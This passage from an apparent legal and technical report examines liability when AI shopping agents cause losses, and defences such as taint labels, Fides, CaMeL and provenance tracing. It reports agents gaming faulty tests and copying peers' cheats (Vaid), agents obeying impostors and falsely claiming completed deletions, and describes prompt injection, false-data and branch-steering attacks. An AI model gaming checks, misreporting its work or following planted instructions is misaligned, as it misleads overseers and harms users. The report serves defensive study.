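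The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* CG 35 08 (2025), for companies that insure their products separately, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its *Exclusion* CG 40 48 (2025) removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would apply if an agent falsely called a plumber a fraud, but not if something the agent bought flooded a kitchen.

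All these forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which covers the model inside a shopping agent. An insurer could argue that the flood arose out of generative AI even though the agent copied the part number correctly from a faulty guide. The operator could reply that the guide caused the flood, but US courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly.

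The exclusions make less difference to the €1,400, because general liability insurance seldom covered purely financial losses anyway. The law firm Fenwick explains that technology errors and omissions policies, which cover losses from faulty software and services, could cover AI failures without mentioning AI. Insurers are now explicitly covering AI or, more often, excluding it. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them.

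Some companies sell insurance to fill the gap. Testudo planned a policy that covers other people's financial losses from AI errors, which could include the user's €1,400. Its co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. According to Independent Agent, Testudo did not intend to insure companies that customise a model for a specific application. Many operators of shopping agents do that, so they would need cover elsewhere.

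## Harm that starts with another agent's message

A web page or a tool gives an agent information, but another agent can also assign it work, report a job as finished, or claim that somebody has approved a payment. In the false-message case, the buyer's agent pays €1,400 because the seller's agent falsely reports that the user agreed.

### What gets lost between agents

In many agent products, one agent, often called an orchestrator, splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents, which may split them again. A language model usually writes each handover as a short text. A request for "a boiler part for at most €200, and ask me if you're unsure" might reach the third agent as "order valve 4417". That message doesn't show who gave the order, how much the agent may spend or whether anybody checked the part number.

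In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation should transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. They warn that agents in a long chain tend to carry out any request that breaks no obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unchallenged. They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. That would help with "order valve 4417", but users won't keep using an agent that questions every handover.

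How much an operator can do about this depends on whose agents are involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. An operator that runs all the agents can attach the user's limits to every handover and switch off an agent that misbehaves. It can do neither with a stranger's agent on the open internet, which may also be trying to get the best price for the other side.

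### How agents copy and mislead one another

An operator that runs all the agents still cannot assume their messages are reliable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited code written to fool the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

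All the agents used the same model and worked under the same rule. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file showing their teammates' submissions from the previous round, with code that passed the tests labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label affected copying, but rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: the label acts as permission, and the cheat supplies a method that works when every honest attempt fails.

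Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

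Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often a shopping agent would accept a false approval. The comparison with the 7% is more useful for liability, because an operator that had tested these agents one at a time would have seen only the lower figure. After these results, an operator that connects agents without testing them together will find it harder to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

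In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to mislead six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. The agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them, and in one case an agent disclosed records of 124 emails. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner and let that person delete its files. The same agent, without being asked, gave a second agent a set of rules that an outsider could rewrite. Agents sometimes reported success when they had failed, as when one claimed to have deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox.

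Cooperation sometimes helped, as when one agent warned another about a suspicious request and both then adopted a more cautious policy. In another test, two agents rightly rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's account. But they checked by asking that same account, and each took the other's agreement as further evidence. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples in early-stage software, so their results show that these failures happen, but not how often.

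### When every agent did its job

Suppose the buyer's agent resends an order whenever ten minutes pass without a confirmation. The seller's agent treats each message as a new order and confirms orders after a little over an hour. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the combination results in an order for seven parts at €200 each. The user pays €1,400, although no single payment exceeded the limit.

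The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that does not bind courts, considers how English law's doctrine for harm with several causes might apply to AI. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. A court can hold a company liable for materially contributing to such damage even without proof that its waste alone made the difference. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes a separate line of cases for when science cannot identify the source of a harm. In those cases, it may be enough that a defendant materially increased the risk.

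However, Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) points out that material contribution applies only where there are multiple wrongdoers, and the example of the seven boiler parts may involve no wrongdoers.

That does not settle the matter, because a court judges the companies' conduct, not their agents'. An operator may have been careless in choosing the rules its agent followed perfectly. Here, a court would ask why neither operator had numbered each order so that the seller's software could recognise a repeat. This is an old and cheap precaution in online trade, and leaving it out may well be negligent. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, negligence law leaves the loss with the user. Other rules may still help. An EU consumer can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, which would cover the six spare valves but not damage from a flood.

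### Dividing the loss among operators

When several companies were careless, a court can hold each of them liable for the whole loss, which is called joint and several liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant with 1% of the fault under joint and several liability, but only $1,000 under proportionate liability. Some US states compromise by holding a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it has more than half the fault.

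Gabison and Xian expect US courts to resort to joint liability when they cannot separate the agents' contributions to the harm, partly because it avoids a dispute between expert witnesses. Joint liability helps the victim, who can leave the companies to argue over logs that only they hold, but it is hard on a small company whose agent played a minor part, especially if the company most at fault is bankrupt.

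Dividing fault into shares can also leave a victim worse off, because jurors who cannot blame the AI system may blame the victim or the user instead. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases about harm from generative AI, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, so they had to reassign that blame. They moved it to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. That would protect a victim if jurors shifted the blame to a user who cannot pay, but not if they shifted it to the victim.

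Another approach is to hold the company that connected the agents responsible. Kolt cites the US rule that a principal is liable for carelessly selecting, supervising or controlling an agent, and proposes something comparable for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Mukherjee and Chang extend the idea to platforms where thousands of agents interact, since leaving those interactions unmoderated is itself a decision about safety. The case is strongest when one operator chose all the agents and could have tested them together. Gabison and Xian object that if only the orchestrator's side pays, nobody has a reason to improve the other agents, though the operator could pass some of the cost to those agents' makers by contract. The approach helps little when two strangers' agents find each other online.

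Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would divide responsibility by causal influence. They define a party's contribution as

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed or neutralised).

A contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or compensation schemes.

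In the false-message case, suppose the payment needed both the seller's false claim and the buyer's failure to check it. Removing either one reduces the probability of harm from 1 to 0, so κ is 1 for each operator. Scaling these equal values to cover the whole loss gives each operator a share of €700.

The formula fails when there are more causes than the harm required. Suppose the buyer's agent pays as soon as two other agents confirm the user's approval, and three companies' agents all carelessly confirm it. If any one of them had not, the other two would still have been enough. Each company's κ is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, so none of the three bears any responsibility. Material contribution exists to prevent this kind of result. κ is also hard to estimate in practice. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues predict from an agent's early steps whether its task will fail, which is a different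 problem from dividing the blame afterwards.

Joint liability is the better rule for compensating a victim, at least when the companies hold the evidence. Causal shares are more useful for dividing the bill between the companies, which can also agree on a split in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that such a contract does not cover harm to strangers. If two operators agree to pay €700 each, for example, their agreement does not limit what a neighbour with a flooded flat can claim. The paper also notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open how such a contract would interact with negligence and agency law.

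### The false approval

The seller's operator has a weak case for keeping the €1,400, because a seller can't create the user's authority by claiming it exists. Unless something else bound the user to the order, the seller should take the part back and refund the price.

The user may also have a claim based on the statement itself. Under English law, as the New Law Journal explains, a misrepresentation is a false statement by one party or its agent that induces the other to enter a contract. US law allows claims for negligent misrepresentation, a doctrine that *Acting with AI* applies to agents. Such a claim can cover purely financial loss from a careless false statement made in business, if the victim was justified in relying on it. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the UK statement suggests that a company may be liable for its chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot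 as communicating on its behalf. An agent that negotiates sales for a shop fits that description well.

If the seller's operator told its agent to report approvals it had not received, the operator committed fraud. If a third company's agent supplied the false information, the seller's operator can try to recover its loss from that company, but its own agent still presented the claim as fact.

The seller's best argument is that the buyer's agent should have checked the claim, and this is correct. The claim came from the side that stood to gain, it concerned the buyer's own user, and asking that user would have taken one message. Believing a claim about the seller's stock would have been more excusable, because the agent had no easy way to verify it. The agent also has to reach its user through a channel that the seller's side cannot influence, or it repeats the mistake of the two agents that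 asked the suspect account.

The buyer's operator is more responsible for that failure than the user, who had set a limit and had no reason to expect the agent to ignore it. A court might still count it against the user, because the agent was acting on the user's behalf. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that, in English law, any reduction in damages for the victim's own carelessness will depend largely on whether the user is a business and how far anyone checked the output. A household should therefore fare better than a company's purchasing department. If the seller has disappeared, the buyer's operator should pay, since enforcing the limit or asking a single question would have prevented the loss.

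### Signed delegation and agent identifiers

A signed approval can make some of those questions unnecessary. To make a digital signature, software combines a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. *Who is the 'I' in AI* (2026) describes a credential in which an agent's owner signs a statement that names the agent and sets out what it may do and for how long. For example, the statement might allow the agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A separate ownership record links the agent to the person responsible for it and does not expire with the permission.

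Agents can pass such permissions on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits the owner can attach. An agent might be allowed to act only in the EU, to delegate only a fixed number of times, or to proceed only after several people approve. Because agents delegate while they work, software has to check the chain of delegation whenever an agent tries to act.

If the user signed such a permission for the boiler part, the message "order valve 4417" would arrive with the user's limits attached. Software could then refuse the €1,400 payment, as with signed payment mandates, because the user had not signed for that amount.

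A valid signature does not make a statement true. The seller's agent could sign its false report with the seller's key, which would help the user prove who sent the report but would not make it count as the user's approval. A signature also does not prove that the right person used the key, since a thief with an unlocked phone may be able to sign too. Even a genuine message can mislead. In Vaid's experiments, the "accepted" label was accurate because the code had passed the tests, but agents treated it as permission to break the rule, and signing the label would not have prevented that.

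Identifiers, which give each agent a lasting name or number, have similar limits. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent detected an impostor in one conversation by checking the account number, but relied on the displayed name in a new one. The receiving software has to check the identifier every time, and somebody has to verify the company behind it. A marketplace can require these checks of its members, but on the open internet a fraudster may be able to register a new identity after every theft. Shapira and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity and authorisation priorities in February 2026.

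A credential is more useful to a victim if it leads to the agent's operator than if it names a user as "owner". Naming the user does not oblige a court to make that user pay, and it does not make the user any better able to supervise the agent. A cautious operator could refuse to let its agents pay anyone it cannot trace to a registered business. Its users would miss a few good deals, but they would know whom to sue after a false approval.

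## Tracing which information led to which action

A signature can show who sent a message to an agent, but not whether the agent acted on it. An agent that pays €1,400 to a stranger may have read a dozen pages beforehand, only one of which affected its decision. Holding the right party responsible requires knowing where each piece of information came from and what it influenced. Engineers confusingly call both "provenance", although different people record them for different purposes.

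### Origin and influence

Content credentials record what made a file and how it has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file as a signed statement. The statement includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody alters the file without updating the credential, the hash no longer matches.

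If a boiler manufacturer signed its parts list in this way, an agent's software could confirm that the list came from the manufacturer and that nobody had changed it. But most web pages have no credential, and anyone can strip one from a file, so a missing credential is weak evidence that something is wrong.

The operator's software has to record how retrieved content influences the agent, starting when the agent receives it. The record might show that the agent opened a certain repair guide, took a part number from it and put that number in an order.

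As with signed messages between agents, neither record makes the content true. The faulty repair guide could carry a valid credential, and the operator's record could correctly trace the purchase to it, but the kitchen would still flood. Together, the two records would show that the guide's author printed the wrong number and the agent copied it accurately, which the user needs to know before deciding whom to blame.

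### A graph of items, steps and links

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents and describes an agent's run as a graph. Some points in the graph are items with content, such as a page, a message or a part number, and others are steps, such as a search or a payment. Typed links connect them. In the boiler purchase, the step "open page" generates the guide's text, the part number derives from that text, and the step "place order" uses the part number.

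An ordinary log lists the same events in time order, but an agent may make a payment just after reading a page that it ignored. Wang and colleagues therefore record the time of each event but do not treat one event coming before another as a link between them.

They also separate content that supports a decision from content that merely influences it. Content supports a decision if it gives a good reason for that decision, and influences it if the agent would have acted differently without the content. A planted instruction can cause a payment without giving any reason to think the user owes the money.

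| Case | Did the content influence the agent? | Did it support the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Yes | Yes, the guide really gives that number, though the number is wrong |
| Misread source | Yes | No, the table lists another number for this boiler |
| Planted instruction | Yes | No, it gives no reason to pay |
| False message | Yes | Only if the agent takes the seller's word for it |

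The column on support separates the two floods. It can't reveal that the guide was wrong, because that takes a source outside the graph.

Each link also has to be established differently. The operator's software can automatically record that a step used a page. A person or another model has to judge whether the page supports the action. Showing that the page influenced the action usually requires an experiment, such as running the task again without the page. Wang and colleagues argue that more detailed logging can't replace that experiment, and would rather spend a limited budget on making tasks replayable and agreeing on how to judge support. They place little weight on an agent's own explanation, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

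A model's output varies from run to run, so replaying a task once would prove little. If the agent made the €1,400 payment in nine of ten replays with the hidden text and in none of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that the text caused the payment. The operator can run this comparison only if it saved the page as the agent received it.

### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

Such graphs predate AI agents. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model called W3C PROV. It has three basic classes: entities, which are data or other things; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, the people or software responsible for activities. "Agent" is therefore broader here than in the rest of this report, and a PROV record can link a step taken by an AI system to the company that runs it. The link shows who was in charge of the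 step, but a court would still have to decide the legal consequences.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding the tools an agent runs and each call to a model, including the prompt and response. Once a programmer adds a line of code to each tool and routes model calls through a wrapper, the software records the links while the agent works.

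Researchers tested this kind of tracing on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and an agent chooses the settings. Because each choice affects the next, one invented figure could spoil everything printed after it. A graph linking the data, decisions and layers lets a researcher trace a bad layer back through the agent's decisions to the data behind them, or find every layer that a bad decision affected.

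The evaluation of PROV-AGENT was preliminary and included no attacker, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. PROV-AGENT records the whole prompt behind a decision, but not which part of it changed the model's response. If the prompt contained ten web pages, the graph shows only that all ten were present.

### Following a label to the payment

A taint label marks data from an untrusted source and stays with it as the agent uses it. Security engineers call the general method information-flow control, and it is decades older than language models. They can use it to stop an action or to explain one afterwards.

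With a simple agent and the planted instruction, it works like this:

| Step | What enters or leaves the context | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sets up the agent | Standing instructions | Trusted |
| The user gives the task | "Buy this part for at most €200" | Trusted |
| The agent opens a page | A repair guide with hidden text | Untrusted |
| The model reads the whole context | A request to pay €1,400 to a certain account | Untrusted |
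| Software checks the request | The payment tool accepts only trusted requests | Refused |

The important rule is that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Engineers write this as T ⊔ U = U, where T is trusted and U is untrusted. The model produced its payment request after reading both the user's task and the page, so the request is untrusted. The software can apply this rule without recognising the attack or understanding the page, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker.

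Labels for untrusted information also apply when the attacker wrote no instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists false data as a separate kind of attack, for example a false value that an agent then uses in a payment. A filter that looks for commands would miss a page that gives a thief's account number as the shop's, but a label would still mark the number as untrusted.

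Labels can therefore catch thefts that a spending limit misses. A €190 payment to a thief is within the user's €200 limit but fails the label check. But an honest purchase fails it too, because the agent also found the shop, the part and the price on the web.

### Fides and CaMeL

Two well-known designs try to keep the protection without making the agent useless. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans the task and calls the tools, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

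*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system from Microsoft. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planner can forward the email to the user's manager without reading it. If the planner needs something from the text, it can have an isolated model extract it or read the text itself. If it reads the text itself, Fides treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted.

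Fides can also restrict the isolated model to a short answer. If the question is whether the part is in stock, a yes or no cannot contain a hidden command, so the operator may decide to let the planner use it. The answer can still be wrong if the page contains false stock information.

Each piece of data in Fides has two labels. The integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data from several sources is combined, only people on every source's list may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The confidentiality label would help in the case of the leaked customer address, because the thief is not on the list of people who may read the address.

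CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates control from data more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. For the boiler, the program might find a guide, extract the part number, find a shop that sells the part, and pay if the price is €200 or less. Conventional software runs the program, and the isolated model reads the pages and supplies the values the program needs.

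The agent then can't follow a hidden instruction to send €1,400 to an account, because the plan has no such step. The attacker can still try to change a value that the plan leaves blank, for instance by getting the reading model to return the attacker's account as the shop's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a way to test the whole plan before any of it runs. One of their sample rules is that whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from a tainted source. A plan that would break the rule goes back to the planner for repair.

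### What the protection costs

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a public set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with matching attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none with Fides and its checks. They also measured how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with checks |
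|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovers part of what simple labelling loses, except in travel. There, the rules allowed most actions anyway, and the stored names confused the planner. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised Fides's travel score to 68%.

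The zero deserves some caution because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo places an attack, and a real operator has no such list. They also excluded attacks that only corrupt the text of an answer, such as an email that causes the agent to write an empty summary. That exclusion is harmless when the agent is making a payment, but such attacks can still harm a user who relies on the summary.

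CaMeL shows the same pattern in tests by other groups. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With the checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. That comparison comes from an interested party, but CaMeL's completion rates in the two papers are close enough to be believable.

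Better models will not recover all of the loss, because some tasks conflict with the rules. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the labels are meant to prevent.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) think such comparisons are unfair to labels. Many deployed agents already ask a person to approve any step with consequences, but the tests treat an agent without checks as if it never had to ask. With labels, the software needs to ask only when a step would break a rule. On AgentDojo, simple label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, and a planner that knew the rules cut them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with Fides.

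Part of the reduction in approval requests comes from having users approve information instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving each job separately. The risk is planted instructions, because a user who vouches for a page with invisible text has approved something they couldn't see. An operator that offers this option should show the user the text the agent will read.

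### Where labels break down

The simplest failure, which researchers call label creep, is that labels spread until nearly everything is marked untrusted. Labels only accumulate, so the label on one untrusted page can pass to a summary, then to the agent's memory, then to another agent that reads that memory.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated in November how sensitivity labels spread between tool calls, without using any language models. They generated more than 9,000 artificial tasks, labeled some of the tool calls sensitive, and counted how many other calls the label reached under different arrangements of agents. Labels spread least when agents that needed to communicate could do so directly. In one comparison, routing messages through a central orchestrator made about five percentage points more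 of the calls sensitive, because the orchestrator was exposed to everything. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread. Adding agents also reduced it, but created many more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. No arrangement stopped the spread, so somebody has to decide when it is safe to remove a label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much of the source remains in the result. A part number taken from one page would carry much more of that page's label than a summary of fifty pages would. This would reduce false alarms, but an operator would have to choose a threshold, and attackers would look for ways to stay under it.

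Untrusted content can also influence a choice that the plan leaves open. Suppose the planner writes "if the guide says the valve is discontinued, buy the repair kit". A false guide can then determine whether the agent buys the valve or the repair kit, though it can't add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this branch steering and acknowledges that its system allows it.

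Software that labels data as trusted or untrusted can miss a web page's influence on an agent's decision. Suppose a plan starts with "safe to buy = yes" and changes it to "no" if the page mentions a recall. If the page omits the recall, "safe to buy" stays "yes" and keeps its original trusted label, even though its value now depends on the page. Garby and colleagues found this kind of gap in CaMeL. They built an alternative whose label rules come with computer-checked proofs, and it failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

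Both failures involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can settle that case, because the user did want the agent to follow the instructions in the file. The case is very close to OpenAI's example of the altered web page and leaves the same legal question of how much authority the user gave the author of the file or page.

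Rules about payments are hard to apply to shopping agents that work through a browser, because such rules need a tool with a recognisable meaning, such as "send money". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an agent working through a screen mostly clicks, and software can't tell from a click alone whether it buys something or closes a window. An operator that wants to use labels therefore has a reason to connect its agent directly to a payment service.

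Finally, a language model's rewording can obscure where information came from. The model may translate a hidden instruction or work it into a summary, so that no phrase of the original remains. Software that treats everything the model writes as tainted will catch this, but with more label creep. Looking for copied text instead avoids the extra creep but misses the paraphrase. An investigator working only from an old log has the same difficulty.

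### Reconstructing influence with NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to reconstruct what information influenced an agent's actions after the agent has acted. It builds a provenance graph from the log and stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can still trace a payment on Thursday to a page the agent read on Monday.

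For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint searches for traces of every untrusted source that could have reached it. It starts with the test that needs the least compute, which looks for a unique code that NeuroTaint added to the source earlier. It then looks for overlapping text, and after that for passages with a similar meaning, comparing long pages piece by piece so that it doesn't miss a single hidden sentence. This detects most paraphrases.

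If none of those tests finds anything, the source may still have affected the decision without leaving a trace in the text. NeuroTaint then replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "no relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influenced the action in half of them.

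| | NeuroTaint | Fides-style tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of influence found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

It found 37 of the 40 cases in which content had influenced a choice without any of its words appearing in the action. Most of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or a long path through memory.

The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint. Its developers built the test around the kinds of influence it is designed to detect, while Fides was built to block actions, so it makes sense for it to treat any path from a page to a payment as dangerous. On an older set of attacks, the two scored almost the same. The main results also come from a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of cases found fell to 55%, partly because many of the attacks had no effect on that model, so there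 was nothing to trace.

Even an 8% rate of false alarms would be too high for checking every task. The invented operator whose agents carry out a million tasks a year, 100 of them with a planted instruction, would get about 80,000 false alarms and find about 94 real cases. The scenarios without influence were partly designed to be confusing, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. A true alarm doesn't mean that anything went wrong, because an accurate guide influences a purchase just as much as a hostile one. NeuroTaint makes more sense for investigating a complaint, where the harm is known and the question is which page led to it.

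Its test for hidden influence is weaker evidence than a replay because it relies on one model's prediction of what another would have done. It also removes sources one at a time. If two pages carried the same hidden instruction and either would have been enough to cause the action, removing one leaves the other, and the test could wrongly find that neither page influenced the action. The formula of Hu and colleagues has the same flaw, which is why it assigns no responsibility to three careless companies.

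### Influence is not fault

Hu and colleagues call explicit provenance a necessary condition for responsible agentic AI. They argue that harm often comes from a combination of parts that each passed inspection, so without a record of how the parts interacted, every company can blame another. They want the record to measure each party's contribution, be traceable to what happened, and be available early enough for someone to intervene.

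Legal liability does not always depend on tracing an agent's action to the information that caused it. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer without knowing why the chatbot gave it. The EU's new product liability directive lets a court presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. A user whose agent paid seven times the agreed limit can complain that nothing enforced the limit, without showing which retrieved text caused the payment. If liability required provenance records, operators could protect themselves by not keeping any.

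The more basic objection is that influence and fault are different things. The manufacturer's accurate table influenced the purchase that flooded the kitchen, because without it the agent would have had no row to misread, but nobody would hold the manufacturer liable for that. Negligence is also often a failure to act. An operator that left out a payment limit, for example, added nothing to the agent's context, so it might not appear in a graph of which text led to which action.

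Hu and colleagues partly accept this, since their formula also requires foreseeability. They judge it by the information a party had or should have had, so that a company can't escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. Assigning responsibility then depends mostly on a judgment made outside the graph about what a careful company would have known and done.

Provenance is still nearly indispensable for some disputes. Without it, the owner of the flooded kitchen can't tell whether the guide was wrong or the agent misread it. Two operators who blame each other's agents need it to work out how much each should pay. It is also the best defence for a page's author or a tool maker who has done nothing wrong.

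### Would a workable method raise the standard of care?

A lawyer for the user who lost €1,400 might compare the missing labels to the missing radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, where common practice did not excuse the tugboats' owners. Researchers at Microsoft and Google have shown that labelling stops attacks in tests, and anyone can download working code.

The operator's best reply is that strict labels stop the agent from completing some tasks, whereas a radio didn't stop the tug from towing. In the earlier calculation, planted instructions cost the hypothetical operator's users at most €2,800 a year. If labels blocked 1% of a million ordinary tasks, 10,000 users would have to finish the job themselves. Valuing the inconvenience at €1 each gives a total of €10,000, and the measured share of tasks lost was far above 1%. On those figures, a court shouldn't expect a shopping agent to apply strict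 labels to everything it does.

A narrower version is much harder to refuse. The operator could check labels only when the agent wants to send a bank transfer to an account the user has never paid and, if the account number came from a web page, ask the user to approve the transfer. A shopping agent seldom needs to make such a transfer. If it happened 100 times a year, the inconvenience would cost about €100, plus the cost of building the check. Where an operator already asks for approval at every important step, the results of Kolluri and colleagues suggest that labels could even save users time, so the check would add little burden relative to its benefit.

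The expected precautions should also depend on what the agent can access. An agent that handles hospital records or a company's bank account could cause losses large enough to justify precautions that make it fail at many ordinary tasks. Its operator can also restrict it to a short list of trusted sources, which makes labels less disruptive.

Labels could also be used as evidence against an operator. If its software had marked the thief's account number as untrusted and its settings still allowed the payment, the user would have strong evidence that the operator was careless. Some operators may therefore prefer not to label anything. Courts can remove that incentive by asking what the operator should have known, as Hu and colleagues propose, so that operators can't excuse themselves by choosing not to look.

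In the two flood cases, better tracing probably shouldn't change what the law expects of the operator before the purchase. Both the faulty guide and the accurate one would be labeled untrusted, so a rule strict enough to block one would also block the other. Checking the part number against the manufacturer's list would be less burdensome than such a rule and could prevent either flood.

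## Auditing an agent after harm has occurred

Taint labels and payment limits act before a payment is made. After an agent has paid €1,400 to a stranger or bought a part that floods a kitchen, someone has to work out what happened from the agent's execution record, the stored log of what the agent read, called and sent, and what it had permission to do.

### Five things to establish

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues write the verdict of an audit as

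V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection of the evidence against tampering. They consider a verdict incomplete or untrustworthy if any of the five is missing.

A log can list an action and still contain too little to reconstruct it. If the log shows that an agent queried a database, but not the query's text or results, the auditor learns little more than when the query happened.

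The same final act can be innocent or suspicious, depending on what the agent did before it. In Nian and colleagues' example of an email that disclosed customer data, the agent might first have tried to send a different email, been blocked, reworded the text and then obtained a person's approval. An auditor who saw only the final email could not tell whether the agent had been working around the rule.

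For compliance, the framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". For each rule, an auditor can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log holds. Suppose payments above €200 need the user's approval, but the operator's software never stores approvals. An auditor then can't determine whether the €1,400 payment broke the rule.

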